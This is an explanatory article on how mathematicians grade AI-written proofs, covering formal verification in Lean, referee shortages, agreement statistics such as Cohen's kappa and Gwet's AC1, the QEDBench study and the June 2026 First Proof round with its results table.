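# Expert evaluation of AI answers in advanced mathematics: reliable judgements from few experts, and correctness versus helpfulness

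## What it takes to judge a mathematical answer

In expert evaluation of AI answers in advanced mathematics, trained mathematicians judge a language model's answers to mathematical questions. The questions range from university exercises to open research problems. Developers use the judgements to measure their models, and mathematicians use them to decide which AI-written proofs they can build on. Evaluation is difficult because few people have the training to tell whether an answer is correct, and because a correct answer may still be useless to the person who asked.

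### Numbers, proofs and explanations

Numerical answers are the easiest to judge. For example, the remainder when 2¹⁰⁰ is divided by 7 is 2. A program can mark a million replies to this question by comparing them with an answer key, which requires no mathematical understanding. But a model may reach 2 by luck or bad reasoning, and this comparison won't detect that.

Most of advanced mathematics calls for proofs, and no such key exists for them. A theorem usually has many valid proofs, which may have almost no ideas in common, so a correct answer can look nothing like the examiner's own. A wrong answer can also look very much like a correct proof. The schoolbook proof that √2 is irrational (that no fraction equals it) supposes that √2 = a/b in lowest terms. Squaring gives a² = 2b², so a is even. It follows that b is even as well, which contradicts "lowest terms". Replacing 2 with 4, and "even"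 with "divisible by 4", gives an argument that reads just as smoothly but concludes that √4 is irrational, although √4 is 2. The error is in assuming that if 4 divides a², then 4 divides a. This is true for 2 but not for 4, since 4 divides 2² without dividing 2.

A grader has to spot that step without any surface sign to help. Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, attributes the problem to training that rewards language models for text that looks like a proof, whether or not it is one.

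People also ask for explanations, such as why a theorem holds or what a definition is for. Even a complete list of acceptable answers would not be enough to judge an explanation, because one that works for one reader can fail for another.

### One theorem, three answers

Suppose that a sixteen-year-old who knows fractions, prime numbers and some algebra asks why √2 is irrational, and gets these replies.

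- *The terse answer.* If a² = 2b² for positive whole numbers a and b, then 2 occurs to an even power in the prime factorisation of the left side and to an odd power on the right, which unique factorisation forbids.
- *The advanced answer.* ℤ is integrally closed in ℚ, and √2 is a root of the monic polynomial x² − 2. A rational √2 would therefore be an integer, and 1² < 2 < 2² excludes that.
- *The decimal answer.* Every fraction has a decimal expansion that stops or repeats: 1/4 is 0.25 and 1/3 is 0.333… But √2 is 1.41421356…, and its digits never settle into a repeating block. So √2 is not a fraction.

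The terse answer and the advanced answer are correct by the ordinary standards of mathematicians, which allow a proof to omit steps that a competent reader could supply. The terse answer omits the fact that squaring a number doubles each exponent in its prime factorisation, but this is a minor gap because a mathematician would fill it immediately. The decimal answer fails by the same standards. Each of its sentences is true, but the one about the digits only restates the theorem, and eight digits cannot rule out a repeating block a million digits long. This gap is major because the reader would have to supply an entire proof to fill it.

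Ranking the answers by helpfulness almost reverses the order. The pupil can follow the decimal answer and learns something true about fractions from it, but will wrongly believe they have seen a proof. The advanced answer suits a graduate student, since the same argument covers the roots of every monic polynomial with integer coefficients, but the pupil will get stuck on its first line. The terse answer needs one or two more sentences to be good for the pupil. Judging helpfulness, unlike correctness, requires knowing who is asking. A grader who gives a single overall mark has to weigh the decimal answer's clarity against the gap in its argument, and the mark doesn't show how much weight each received.

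Major gaps in research papers are similar but much harder to see. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes one in Fukui's own work. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist who works on mathematics with AI tools, sent a journal a sixty-page argument that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. One step relied on certain polynomials not being squares of polynomials, but the proof needed the stronger claim that they never take square values. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, yet at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. The journal's reviewer did not look for the error, but replied that papers of this kind almost always contain a hidden error and advised Fukui to write the proof out in Lean. Fukui found the gap by doing so.

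### What a formal proof settles

Lean is a language in which statements and proofs are code and a program checks every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This standard is far stricter than any journal's. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), a post on Proofs and Prompts, a blog where mathematicians discuss AI, describes an attempt by the postdoctoral researcher Benjamin Friedman to prove in Lean that √2 is irrational. His code states that no rational q satisfies q × q = 2, and names the numerator a and the denominator b. Lean flags an error at the claim that a and b share no factor, which a textbook proof assumes without argument by taking the fraction "in lowest terms".

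Such a check can replace only part of a referee's work. Fukui separates five questions that journals put to a referee: whether the argument is free of gaps, whether the paper proves what it claims to, whether the result matters, whether others can read and use it, and who deserves the credit. Checking a proof in Lean settles the first question but only partly settles the second, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement, so a person still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard therefore treats Lean code as an important signal, but one that needs several tests first if an AI wrote the code. Code that compiles also doesn't show that the prose proof it came from is correct, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue at length in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026).

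Within those limits, formal proof can provide certainty that referees cannot. In 1998 Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, with some 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computation. According to Fukui, the referees worked for years and stopped at "99% certain". A formal proof finished in 2014 removed the remaining doubt.

None of this addresses helpfulness. Trombetti (2026) points out in *ProofForum* that a proof can be formally correct without people being able to understand, teach or reuse it. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even after formal verification. That seems a sensible rule for deciding what to publish, but the theorem is still true even if nobody can explain its proof.

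### Why graders are few

Someone must still read the proofs that have no formal version, and judge the exposition of all proofs, whether or not they have one. Few people can do this, partly because mathematicians specialise narrowly. Editors look for referees who have published in the same area, and in some areas there are only a handful. In an extreme case, the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and according to Fukui no referee ever read all of it.

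The work is also slow. *Do We Still Need Mathematical Journals?* (Goldman, 2026) cites figures for four journals from the American Mathematical Society's 2025 backlog report. Their median times from submission to acceptance ranged from 12.2 months at *Advances in Mathematics* to 17.0 months at the *Annals of Applied Probability*. Much of that time is spent waiting rather than reading. Goldman writes that many reviewers put a paper aside for months or years, then skim the introduction and write a hasty report, so a long delay does not guarantee a careful check.

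Referees work voluntarily and largely without credit, as Tao notes, and mathematicians regard refereeing as less prestigious than proving theorems. Craven (2026) argues in *Where will all the papers go?* that mathematicians keep refereeing out of reciprocity, because they want others to referee their papers. A language model can help to write papers, but it does not referee any in return. Craven, a professor at Birmingham, estimates that they could produce two minor but useful papers a day with AI help, including a careful reading of each.

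Others have evidently noticed the same possibility. Craven counts 4,040 mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv in January 2026 and 6,307 in August, a rise of 56%. Comparing two single months is a rough measure, but submissions have also risen across all fields. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), which announces a cap on submissions, reports that arXiv received 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Journals on ScholarOne, a widely used submission platform, received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026). On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and its models had spent an average of three hours on each.

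None of these figures counts referees, and there is less evidence about them. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of peer review, cites a fall at six ecology and evolution journals in the share of review invitations that led to a completed review, from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Mathematics may differ. The London Mathematical Society's *BLMS and JLMS* reports that its *Journal* cut the time from submission to acceptance from 321 days to 265 after reorganising its editors. But that improvement came by 2025, before the surge, and managing referees better does not increase their number. The most direct sign of a shortage is on the website that collects Paul Erdős's problems, where Tao writes that dozens of AI-generated proofs have accumulated. Many are probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert has volunteered to check and vouch for them, and some of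 the people who submitted them say they are not qualified to.

Machines can do part of the reading. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich describes a study in which the OpenAI model GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems of preprints and searched for counterexamples. It reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, and in 1.5% of 137 papers from the following two months. Gehrunger thinks the most likely explanation for the drop is that authors had begun to run such checks before posting, though errors in AI-written arguments may also be harder for a model to find. The later rate amounts to two papers, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A counterexample exists only if the theorem is false, so this method would not fault the decimal answer, whose conclusion that √2 is irrational is true.

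### Getting a verdict from more than one grader

If expert time is scarce, each hour should yield a judgement that another expert would also have reached. One standard tool for this is a rubric, a written scheme that fixes which features of an answer earn which score. For the √2 question, a rubric might give two points for squaring a fraction in lowest terms, three for a justified claim that a is even, and two for the contradiction. Rubrics make graders agree more, but valid answers that take a different route can lose points. Unless this rubric has a clause for such answers, the advanced answer earns no points, because it never mentions even numbers.

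In blind grading, graders do not know who or what produced an answer and usually do not see each other's verdicts. Blinding guards against judgements like that of Fukui's reviewer, who made a correct forecast based on the kind of submission, without establishing anything about the argument itself. Boldt reports that in the June 2026 round of First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research-level problems, several blinded experts judged each answer independently.

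When two graders disagree about an answer, a third grader or an editor reads it and decides. This adjudication takes less work than having a third person grade every answer, because the adjudicator reads only the disputed ones.

How much the graders disagree is itself worth measuring, and the usual statistic is Cohen's kappa. Take 100 proofs that two graders each pass or fail:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails | Total |
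|---|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| First grader fails | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 35 = 75 proofs, so observed agreement is 0.75. Some of that would occur even if both handed out verdicts at random while keeping their own pass rates. Both would then pass a proof with probability 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 and both would fail it with probability 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225, which makes chance agreement 0.50. Kappa is the share of the remaining room that the graders actually fill:

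κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. Correcting for chance can lower the score sharply when nearly all answers deserve the same verdict. If two graders both pass 85 of 100 proofs, both fail 5, and split on the other 10, with each passing five that the other fails, they agree on 90%, more than before. But each passes 90 proofs, so chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.44. A raw agreement rate therefore means little without the graders' pass rates.

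Measures of agreement between referees, such as kappa, also cannot show whether the referees judge correctness reliably, a result that Fukui credits to the philosopher of mathematics Benedikt Löwe. Two graders who both wrongly accept the decimal answer still agree perfectly.

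## How far experts agree when they grade university-level proofs

Proofs from university courses are a good test of how reliably experts grade. The theorems are settled, reference proofs exist, and many people can follow the arguments, so obscure material can't explain disagreements between graders.

### Forty-eight graders and a six-step scale

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) built *QEDBENCH* from 272 problems in ten areas, taken from textbooks and exams for advanced undergraduates and beginning graduate students. They reworded every problem to make it harder for a model to recall a published solution, and collected more than 1,300 proofs from five models. Forty-eight people spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs, roughly 45 minutes per proof. The graders held PhDs in mathematics or theoretical computer science, were working towards one, or had at least taken PhD-level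 courses, and each graded only problems in areas they publish in. Wherever possible, two graders scored a proof independently and a third settled any disagreement. Graders had to justify each score in writing and mark where the errors were.

The scale has six uneven steps:

| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| 1 | A complete, correct proof that is easy to follow |
| 0.9 | One small oversight, such as a missing edge case |
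| 0.75 | One small error that leaves the rest of the proof intact |
| 0.5 | Several small errors, or a medium-sized one that carries over into later steps |
| 0.25 | Errors throughout, or a large early one that invalidates the rest |
| 0 | No proof, or a completely wrong one |

A proof passes if it scores at least 0.9, so the line between 0.9 and 0.75 matters most. It separates proofs that fail to explain a true claim from proofs that contain an error.

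That distinction can be hard to make. One of the problems concerns a graph, a collection of n points with lines joining some of them. Every set of exactly n/2 points has at least n/2 + αn neighbours, for some fixed α > 0. Given sets W₁, W₂, … that each omit at most αn of the points, the task is to find a path whose first point lies in W₁, whose second lies in W₂, and so on. The natural proof tracks Uᵢ, the set of points in Wᵢ that such a path can reach. If Uᵢ contains at least n/2 points, it has at least n/2 + αn neighbours. Wᵢ₊₁ omits at most αn of those, so Uᵢ₊₁ also contains at least n/2 points, and the argument repeats.

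But the assumption covers only sets of exactly n/2 points, and Uᵢ may be larger. The writer can fix this in one line by choosing n/2 points of Uᵢ and applying the assumption to them, since their neighbours are also neighbours of Uᵢ. A solution without that line scores 0.75 and fails, but under a note in the rubric, it scores 0.9 and passes if the writer "clearly intends this step despite the omission". Two competent graders could easily disagree about whether the writer intended it.

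Gonzalez and colleagues had GPT-5.2 Pro draft such a rubric for every problem and Gemini 3.0 Pro check it. The experts then revised each rubric until it matched their own criteria. The researchers told graders to give full credit to any complete proof, even if it took a different approach from the reference solution, but they acknowledge that the scores may still undercount valid but unusual proofs.

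### How the automated graders differed

Seven language models graded the same proofs with the same rubrics. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. For three of the models, the published rates are enough to work out how far each agreed with the experts, including kappa:

| Automated grader | Share of all proofs it passed | Share it passed of those the experts failed | Share it failed of those the experts passed | Kappa with the experts |
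|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 0.28 |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but only because its wrong passes and wrong fails nearly cancelled out. Out of every 100 proofs, it passed about 13 that the experts had failed and failed about 8 that they had passed, so a matching pass rate is weak evidence that two graders agree on individual proofs.

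Whether the models graded too leniently or too harshly depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max scored proofs higher than the experts did, by an average of 0.36 and 0.30 respectively. In complex analysis, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored them about 0.15 lower. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept unstated steps in a standard contour integral because any specialist could supply them, while a model deducts points for each. They also found that Qwen and Llama, but not GPT-5.2 Pro, gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more typeset mathematics, which has nothing to do with correctness.

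Stricter instructions made little difference. When GPT-5.2 Pro graded with a rubric that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof, the correlation between its scores and the experts' fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### How often two people agree

These comparisons treat the experts' final score as the truth. How far that is justified depends on how often two people independently give the same score. Several smaller studies measured this directly.

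Nader, Aljabea and colleagues (2026), in *GTBench*, asked three people with long experience of grading graduate mathematics to judge AI proofs of 11 exercises in graph theory. Five models answered each exercise twice, once with no special instructions and once after an instruction to reason step by step. That made 55 answers for each way of prompting. The graders had a reference solution and did not know which model had written an answer. Kappa for their verdicts of correct or incorrect was as follows:

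| Pair of graders | No special instructions | Step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.61 |

These results don't clearly show that experts find step-by-step answers harder to agree on. Graders 1 and 2 agreed much less on those answers, but graders 1 and 3 agreed more. The fall for graders 1 and 2 could easily be chance, because the samples are small and each kappa has a standard error of very roughly 0.1. The graders accepted about a quarter of the answers, and at that rate a kappa of 0.77 means disagreeing on about 5 answers out of 55, while 0.48 means about 11.

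Length is a plausible reason why prompting might matter. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers averaged 3,976 words without the instruction and 7,611 with it, while GPT-5's averaged 243 and 310. The graders reported trouble finding the core argument in Gemini's answers. Two people who lose track of the argument in a 7,000-word proof may well do so in different places.

Agreement looks worse when graders give marks instead of verdicts. Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, collected 65 answers to first-year exercises at Imperial College London. Students who had already taken the course wrote the answers, some with deliberate mistakes. One person gave every answer a mark out of five, and two others each marked about half of them. The first and second marks were identical for 32.3% of the answers and within one mark for 72.3%, with a correlation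 of 0.49.

The 32.3% rate of identical marks is not comparable with agreement on a simple pass or fail. Two graders who both think a proof is fine can still give it 4 and 5, and this happens more often on a finer scale. But 18 of the 65 answers received marks at least two apart, which the fineness of the scale doesn't explain.

Graders can still disagree when they share a rubric. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers used the same detailed rubric to mark 171 answers from handwritten calculus quizzes, and gave the same score about 45% of the time. This is weaker evidence about experts, since the reviewers came from a team of graduate, undergraduate and high-school students, but the questions were routine calculations, which should be easier to mark consistently than proofs.

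### Missed errors and different standards

Two graders can disagree because one of them overlooked an error, or because they see the same flaw but differ over how much it matters. Pointing out an overlooked error should end the disagreement, but more careful reading won't resolve a difference in standards.

For *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it. Most kept their original verdict, which suggests that they had not simply missed the problem.

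Moore (2016), in *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, had four professors grade six proofs. According to Gohr and colleagues' summary, the grades varied significantly, more because the professors disagreed about how serious a mistake was than because they made outright errors. Six proofs are too few to quantify this, but the finding is consistent with that of Inglis and colleagues.

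The same kind of disagreement is likely wherever a marking scheme distinguishes between degrees of incompleteness. In the scheme that Gohr and colleagues settled on, an answer with "small logical steps omitted" gets four marks and one with "insufficient justification" gets three. The terse proof that √2 is irrational, with its one unstated step, could get either mark. Nader and colleagues left even more to their graders, who each scored the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and then decided which of their own scores counted as correct. A fixed rule for the half marks might have raised the kappas even if the graders had read the proofs no more carefully.

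Graders also apply standards beyond those they are given. The QEDBench rubric allowed steps that any specialist would take for granted. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, the experts still took off 0.5 to 0.75 when a model used an advanced theorem to skip the main part of the proof. That is reasonable in a course, where the point of an exercise is often to prove what the theorem would supply, but a research mathematician who only wanted to know whether the statement was true would have no reason to object.

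A rubric can settle such questions, but somebody has to choose its standard. In an example from Yu and colleagues, one language model graded the same student answer under two rubrics. The student had summed a geometric series correctly but used confusing notation and left the answer unsimplified. The model gave the answer 3 points out of 3 under a rubric that rewarded sound reasoning overall, and 2 under a rubric that assigned points to particular steps. Graders using the same rubric could therefore agree perfectly with each other and still disagree with graders using the other.

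This also limits what adjudication can do. If one grader has found a false step that the other missed, a third person can check it, and the final score will probably be better than either grader's alone. But if the graders disagree over whether a gap is minor, a third person only adds another opinion. These studies of mathematicians used short, undergraduate-level arguments, but AI answers can be long and polished even when they are wrong, so missed errors may well account for more of the disagreement about them.

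### When nearly every verdict is the same

Kappa drops when nearly all answers deserve the same verdict, and this will matter more as models improve. In QEDBench, experts already passed 86.4% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs.

A study of scientific peer review shows how large the effect can be. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists assessed 2,960 individual criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. For 27 of the papers, pairs of scientists assessed the criticisms independently. The pairs agreed on whether a criticism had enough evidence behind it in 88.0% of 583 cases, but kappa was only 0.12. They agreed on whether a criticism was correct in 85.8% of 908 cases, with a kappa of 0.28.

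Kim and colleagues therefore preferred another statistic, Gwet's AC1. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. If q is the average of the two graders' pass rates, then

chance agreement = 2q(1 − q)

AC1 = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

AC1 is based on the idea that graders agree by luck only on answers where they are guessing, and that lopsided verdicts suggest little guessing. If both graders pass half the answers, chance agreement is 0.5 under both AC1 and kappa. If both pass 90%, it falls to 0.18 under AC1 but rises to 0.82 under kappa. The earlier pair of graders who agreed on 90 proofs out of 100 had a kappa of only 0.44, but their AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

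A simpler alternative is the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, which depends only on observed agreement. With two possible verdicts, it is twice the observed agreement minus one, or 0.80 in this example. It appears alongside AC1 in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026).

In the extreme case, one grader gives every answer the same verdict. If one grader passes all 100 proofs and the other passes 95, they agree on 95% of them, but kappa's estimate of chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is zero. This happened to some annotators in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media posts about harms from AI.

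For the scientists' verdicts on evidence, AC1 was 0.86, which is almost perfect agreement by the usual labels. Kappa still reflected a real problem, because the scientists agreed very well about the good criticisms but poorly about which ones were bad. The published figures imply that they split on about 70 of the 583 criticisms and agreed that the evidence was insufficient for fewer than ten. When one scientist found the evidence insufficient, the other did too less than a fifth of the time. For correctness, AC1 was 0.82, and when one scientist judged a criticism incorrect, the other did too about a third of the time.

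AC1 does not show how well graders agree on which proofs are wrong, which matters to anyone who wants them to catch the few wrong proofs in a mostly correct batch. Kappa is low partly because graders disagree about these proofs, but a single number cannot distinguish poor graders from a batch with very few wrong answers. It is safer to publish the counts: how many answers both graders passed, how many both failed, and how many they split on.

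### More graders or more answers

Suppose a developer can pay for 60 gradings and wants to estimate a model's average score on a scale from 0 to 1. Is it better to have three experts grade each of 20 answers, or one expert grade each of 60 answers?

The error in the estimate has two sources. Some answers are better than others, so the average depends on which ones are in the sample. Let the variance from this be 0.10. Graders also differ over the same answer, and let the variance from that be 0.05. With m answers and k independent graders for each,

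standard error = √(0.10/m + 0.05/(mk))

For estimating an average score from a fixed number of grades, it is best to grade as many different answers as possible once each. With 60 grades, one grader on each of 60 answers gives a standard error of √(0.15/60) = 0.05, two on each of 30 give about 0.065, and three on each of 20 give about 0.076. The contribution from the graders stays the same because mk is always 60, but the contribution from the answers increases when fewer are graded.

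However, a developer who does this can't tell how reliable the graders are, because single gradings show only the combined variance of 0.15, not how much of it comes from the graders. Kim and colleagues made a sensible compromise by having two scientists assess 27 of their 82 papers, which was enough to measure agreement, and one scientist assess each of the other 55.

The formula also assumes that graders' differences are random from one answer to the next, but some graders are consistently stricter than others. Suppose that 0.02 of the grader variance of 0.05 comes from this consistent strictness, and that four graders share the 60 answers equally. The standard error then rises from 0.05 to about 0.085, because the strictness of four people averages out much less than 60 independent errors would. With twelve graders marking five answers each, the standard error would be about 0.062, so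 spreading the same number of gradings over more people helps.

Matching graders to their specialities makes it harder to compare results across subjects. In QEDBench, Gemini 3.0 Pro passed 100% of the problems on differential equations and 72.7% of those in combinatorics. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute such gaps to the models, which they think are worse at constructing new objects than at following a standard method. But different experts graded the two subjects, and stricter graders in combinatorics would produce the same pattern. Comparisons between models within one subject are safer. In graph theory, Gemini passed 89.5% of the problems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 15.8%, a gap that general strictness among the graders could not explain.

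### A verdict on one answer

The priorities change for someone who needs to know whether one particular proof is correct, such as a mathematician who wants to build on the result. Having more experts grade that proof helps, but grading other proofs doesn't.

Suppose that each grader is right 85% of the time and that their errors are independent. The majority of three is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

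0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.614 + 0.325 ≈ 0.94

Adjudication gives the same result as a majority vote of three graders with less work, since the third grader cannot change the majority when the first two agree. The first two disagree with probability 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about a quarter of the time, so each proof needs an average of 2.26 gradings instead of 3. This is essentially the procedure of Gonzalez and colleagues. Verdicts are also more reliable when the first two graders agree, at 97% correct, than when the third has to decide, at 85%.

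All this depends on the errors being independent, and they often won't be. A subtle false step that fools one expert is likely to fool another with the same training. Two graders who work from the same reference solution may both reject a valid proof that looks nothing like it. A simple way to model this is to suppose that some proofs mislead every grader, while on the rest the errors are independent. Each grader is still right 85% of the time overall:

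| Share of proofs that mislead every grader | One grader right | Majority of three right | Majority of five right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 94% | 97% |
| 5% | 85% | 92% | 94% |
| 10% | 85% | 89% | 90% |
| 15% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

If every grader misjudges the same 10% of proofs, no panel can be right more than 90% of the time, however large. In the last row, where graders make all their errors on the same proofs, adding graders does not improve accuracy. Unanimous verdicts do not reveal these shared errors. A fourth expert from the same field, using the same rubric, may therefore be less useful than one from a different speciality or one who has not seen the reference solution.

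## First Proof, June 2026: thirty referees grade research-level answers

Research problems are harder to grade than university coursework. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tested AI systems on such problems in February 2026 without appointing any graders. In June its organisers ran a second test with thirty graders.

### A round without graders

On 5 February, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own unpublished research. Anyone could try the questions on any AI system before the team released its proofs, each about five pages or less, eight days later. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) warned that the set was not yet a benchmark, because ten questions were too few and the team had not specified a grading scheme. A human expert would have to assess each answer.

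Nobody had the job of grading the answers; mathematicians discussed them on a public message board, and opinions kept shifting. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that when OpenAI posted its attempts on 14 February, its chief scientist thought six had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one. By 20 February, OpenAI had concluded that its answer to Problem 2 was wrong, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five as having a high chance of being correct.

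Asking more experts did not always help. Google DeepMind's system Aletheia answered Problem 8, a question in symplectic geometry, and the first three outside specialists all judged the proof correct. A mathematician inside Google had reservations, so the team consulted more experts, and in the end five out of seven were in favour. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, found that the seven essentially agreed about the mathematics. None of them reported an error, and most thought that two steps were sketchy. They disagreed about whether a proof with those steps was "publishable after minor revisions", the team's standard for "correct".

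An eighth expert could not have resolved that, because nobody had defined the phrase. The companies also chose their own experts and decided when to stop consulting them. OpenAI had asked its model to expand parts of some proofs after experts commented on them, which made those proofs easier to check but left it unclear how much of the result to credit to the model. There was also far too much to read. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto estimates that the models solved perhaps eight problems between them while producing "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that the organisers found some of the answers almost impossible to vet.

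### From unpublished problem to verdict

For the June round, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and copied the grading procedure of a mathematics journal. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes each stage.

The organisers asked mathematicians for problems that they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages. The contributors also wrote a statement in advance about how new and difficult the argument was. Gilbert, who wrote one of the problems, says in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about 20 candidates. The contributors then tried their problems on several commercial models, under an arrangement that prevented the companies from keeping the text. The organisers dropped two problems at this stage because the published literature nearly contained the answers. One expert referee checked each human proof.

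Four systems took part. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received each problem in a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times to produce and check an answer: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, Moonshot from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. ProofCouncil and Moonshot relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Momus on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours for all ten problems, no human help, and up to 12 pages per answer. The systems submitted 39 answers in total, because errors in OpenAI's service left ProofCouncil without one for Problem 6.

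The organisers asked each problem's authors to suggest referees, and sent invitations until they had three for each problem, or 30 in all. They gave the answers random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that only the editors knew which system had written each one. Each answer went to two or three referees, depending on how intricate the editors thought it was. The editors based this judgement partly on quick opinions from the problem's authors.

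The referees met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. They were to give most weight to correctness and to comment on novelty, exposition and attribution. They could ask one another to clarify a mathematical point but had to reach their own judgements. The editors then read the reports, settled on a single verdict for each answer, and published the verdicts and reports on 10 June.

### Where minor revisions end

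The referees chose among four grades:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining disagreements are about style |
| Minor revisions | There are a few errors, which are easy to correct |
| Major revisions | The execution has a flaw that takes significant work to repair |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable |

The first two count as passes, so the line between minor and major revisions decides whether a system has solved a problem. When some referees asked during the meeting where that line lay, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician who knew the area fixing the error or gap. The revision was minor if the referee would be confident enough in the result that there was "no need to review their correction", and major otherwise.

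This test is stricter than asking whether a competent reader could fill the gap, because a referee may believe that somebody could complete an argument and still want to see how. In ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8, a central claim rested on a supposed fact that is not in the literature. The referees thought it was probably true and had some ideas for a proof, but agreed that proving it would take substantial work. The test therefore ruled out a minor revision. The referees debated only whether to ask for major revisions or reject the answer, and the editors rejected it.

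The test would also have given the seven experts who assessed Aletheia's proof a more specific question. The doubtful step extended a smoothing from the corners of a surface along its edges, and each expert would have had to say whether they would accept that step without seeing the missing details. They might still have disagreed, since a specialist who can picture the repair will be more willing to trust it. But they would have disagreed about that step rather than about what journals generally accept.

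The rules also required that a comprehensible and mathematically correct answer receive at least minor revisions, however bad its exposition or citations. Poor writing and uncredited borrowing could therefore lower its grade by one step at most. Moonshot's answer to Problem 7 was far too long and relied on a term that it never defined, and the referees agreed that it fell below the standard for publication. It still passed with minor revisions because the argument was correct. Good writing could not make up for a serious gap. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 8 was generally lucid but offered only a vague paragraph for the most important step, and it failed.

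That ranking makes sense for a test of whether AI systems can prove things, but it means that a pass is weak evidence that anybody would want to read the proof. Nor does "minor revisions" mean nearly ready for a journal, as it usually would. The rule's only requirement for readability is that an answer be "comprehensible", which is a low bar because the referees were specialists who had hours to work out what an answer meant.

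### The results

The editors passed 17 of the 39 answers, asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19:

| Problem | ProofCouncil (A) | UCLA Moonshot (B) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (C) | Princeton Momus (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3. Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
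| 4. Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 6. Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8. Matroids | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
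| **Passes** | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |

Seven problems received at least one passing answer, but no single system solved all seven. Abouzaid and colleagues think it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved Problem 6 without the technical failure, since it did at least as well as ChatGPT on every other problem. Momus's developers reported that at least four corrupted calls had disrupted its run as well.

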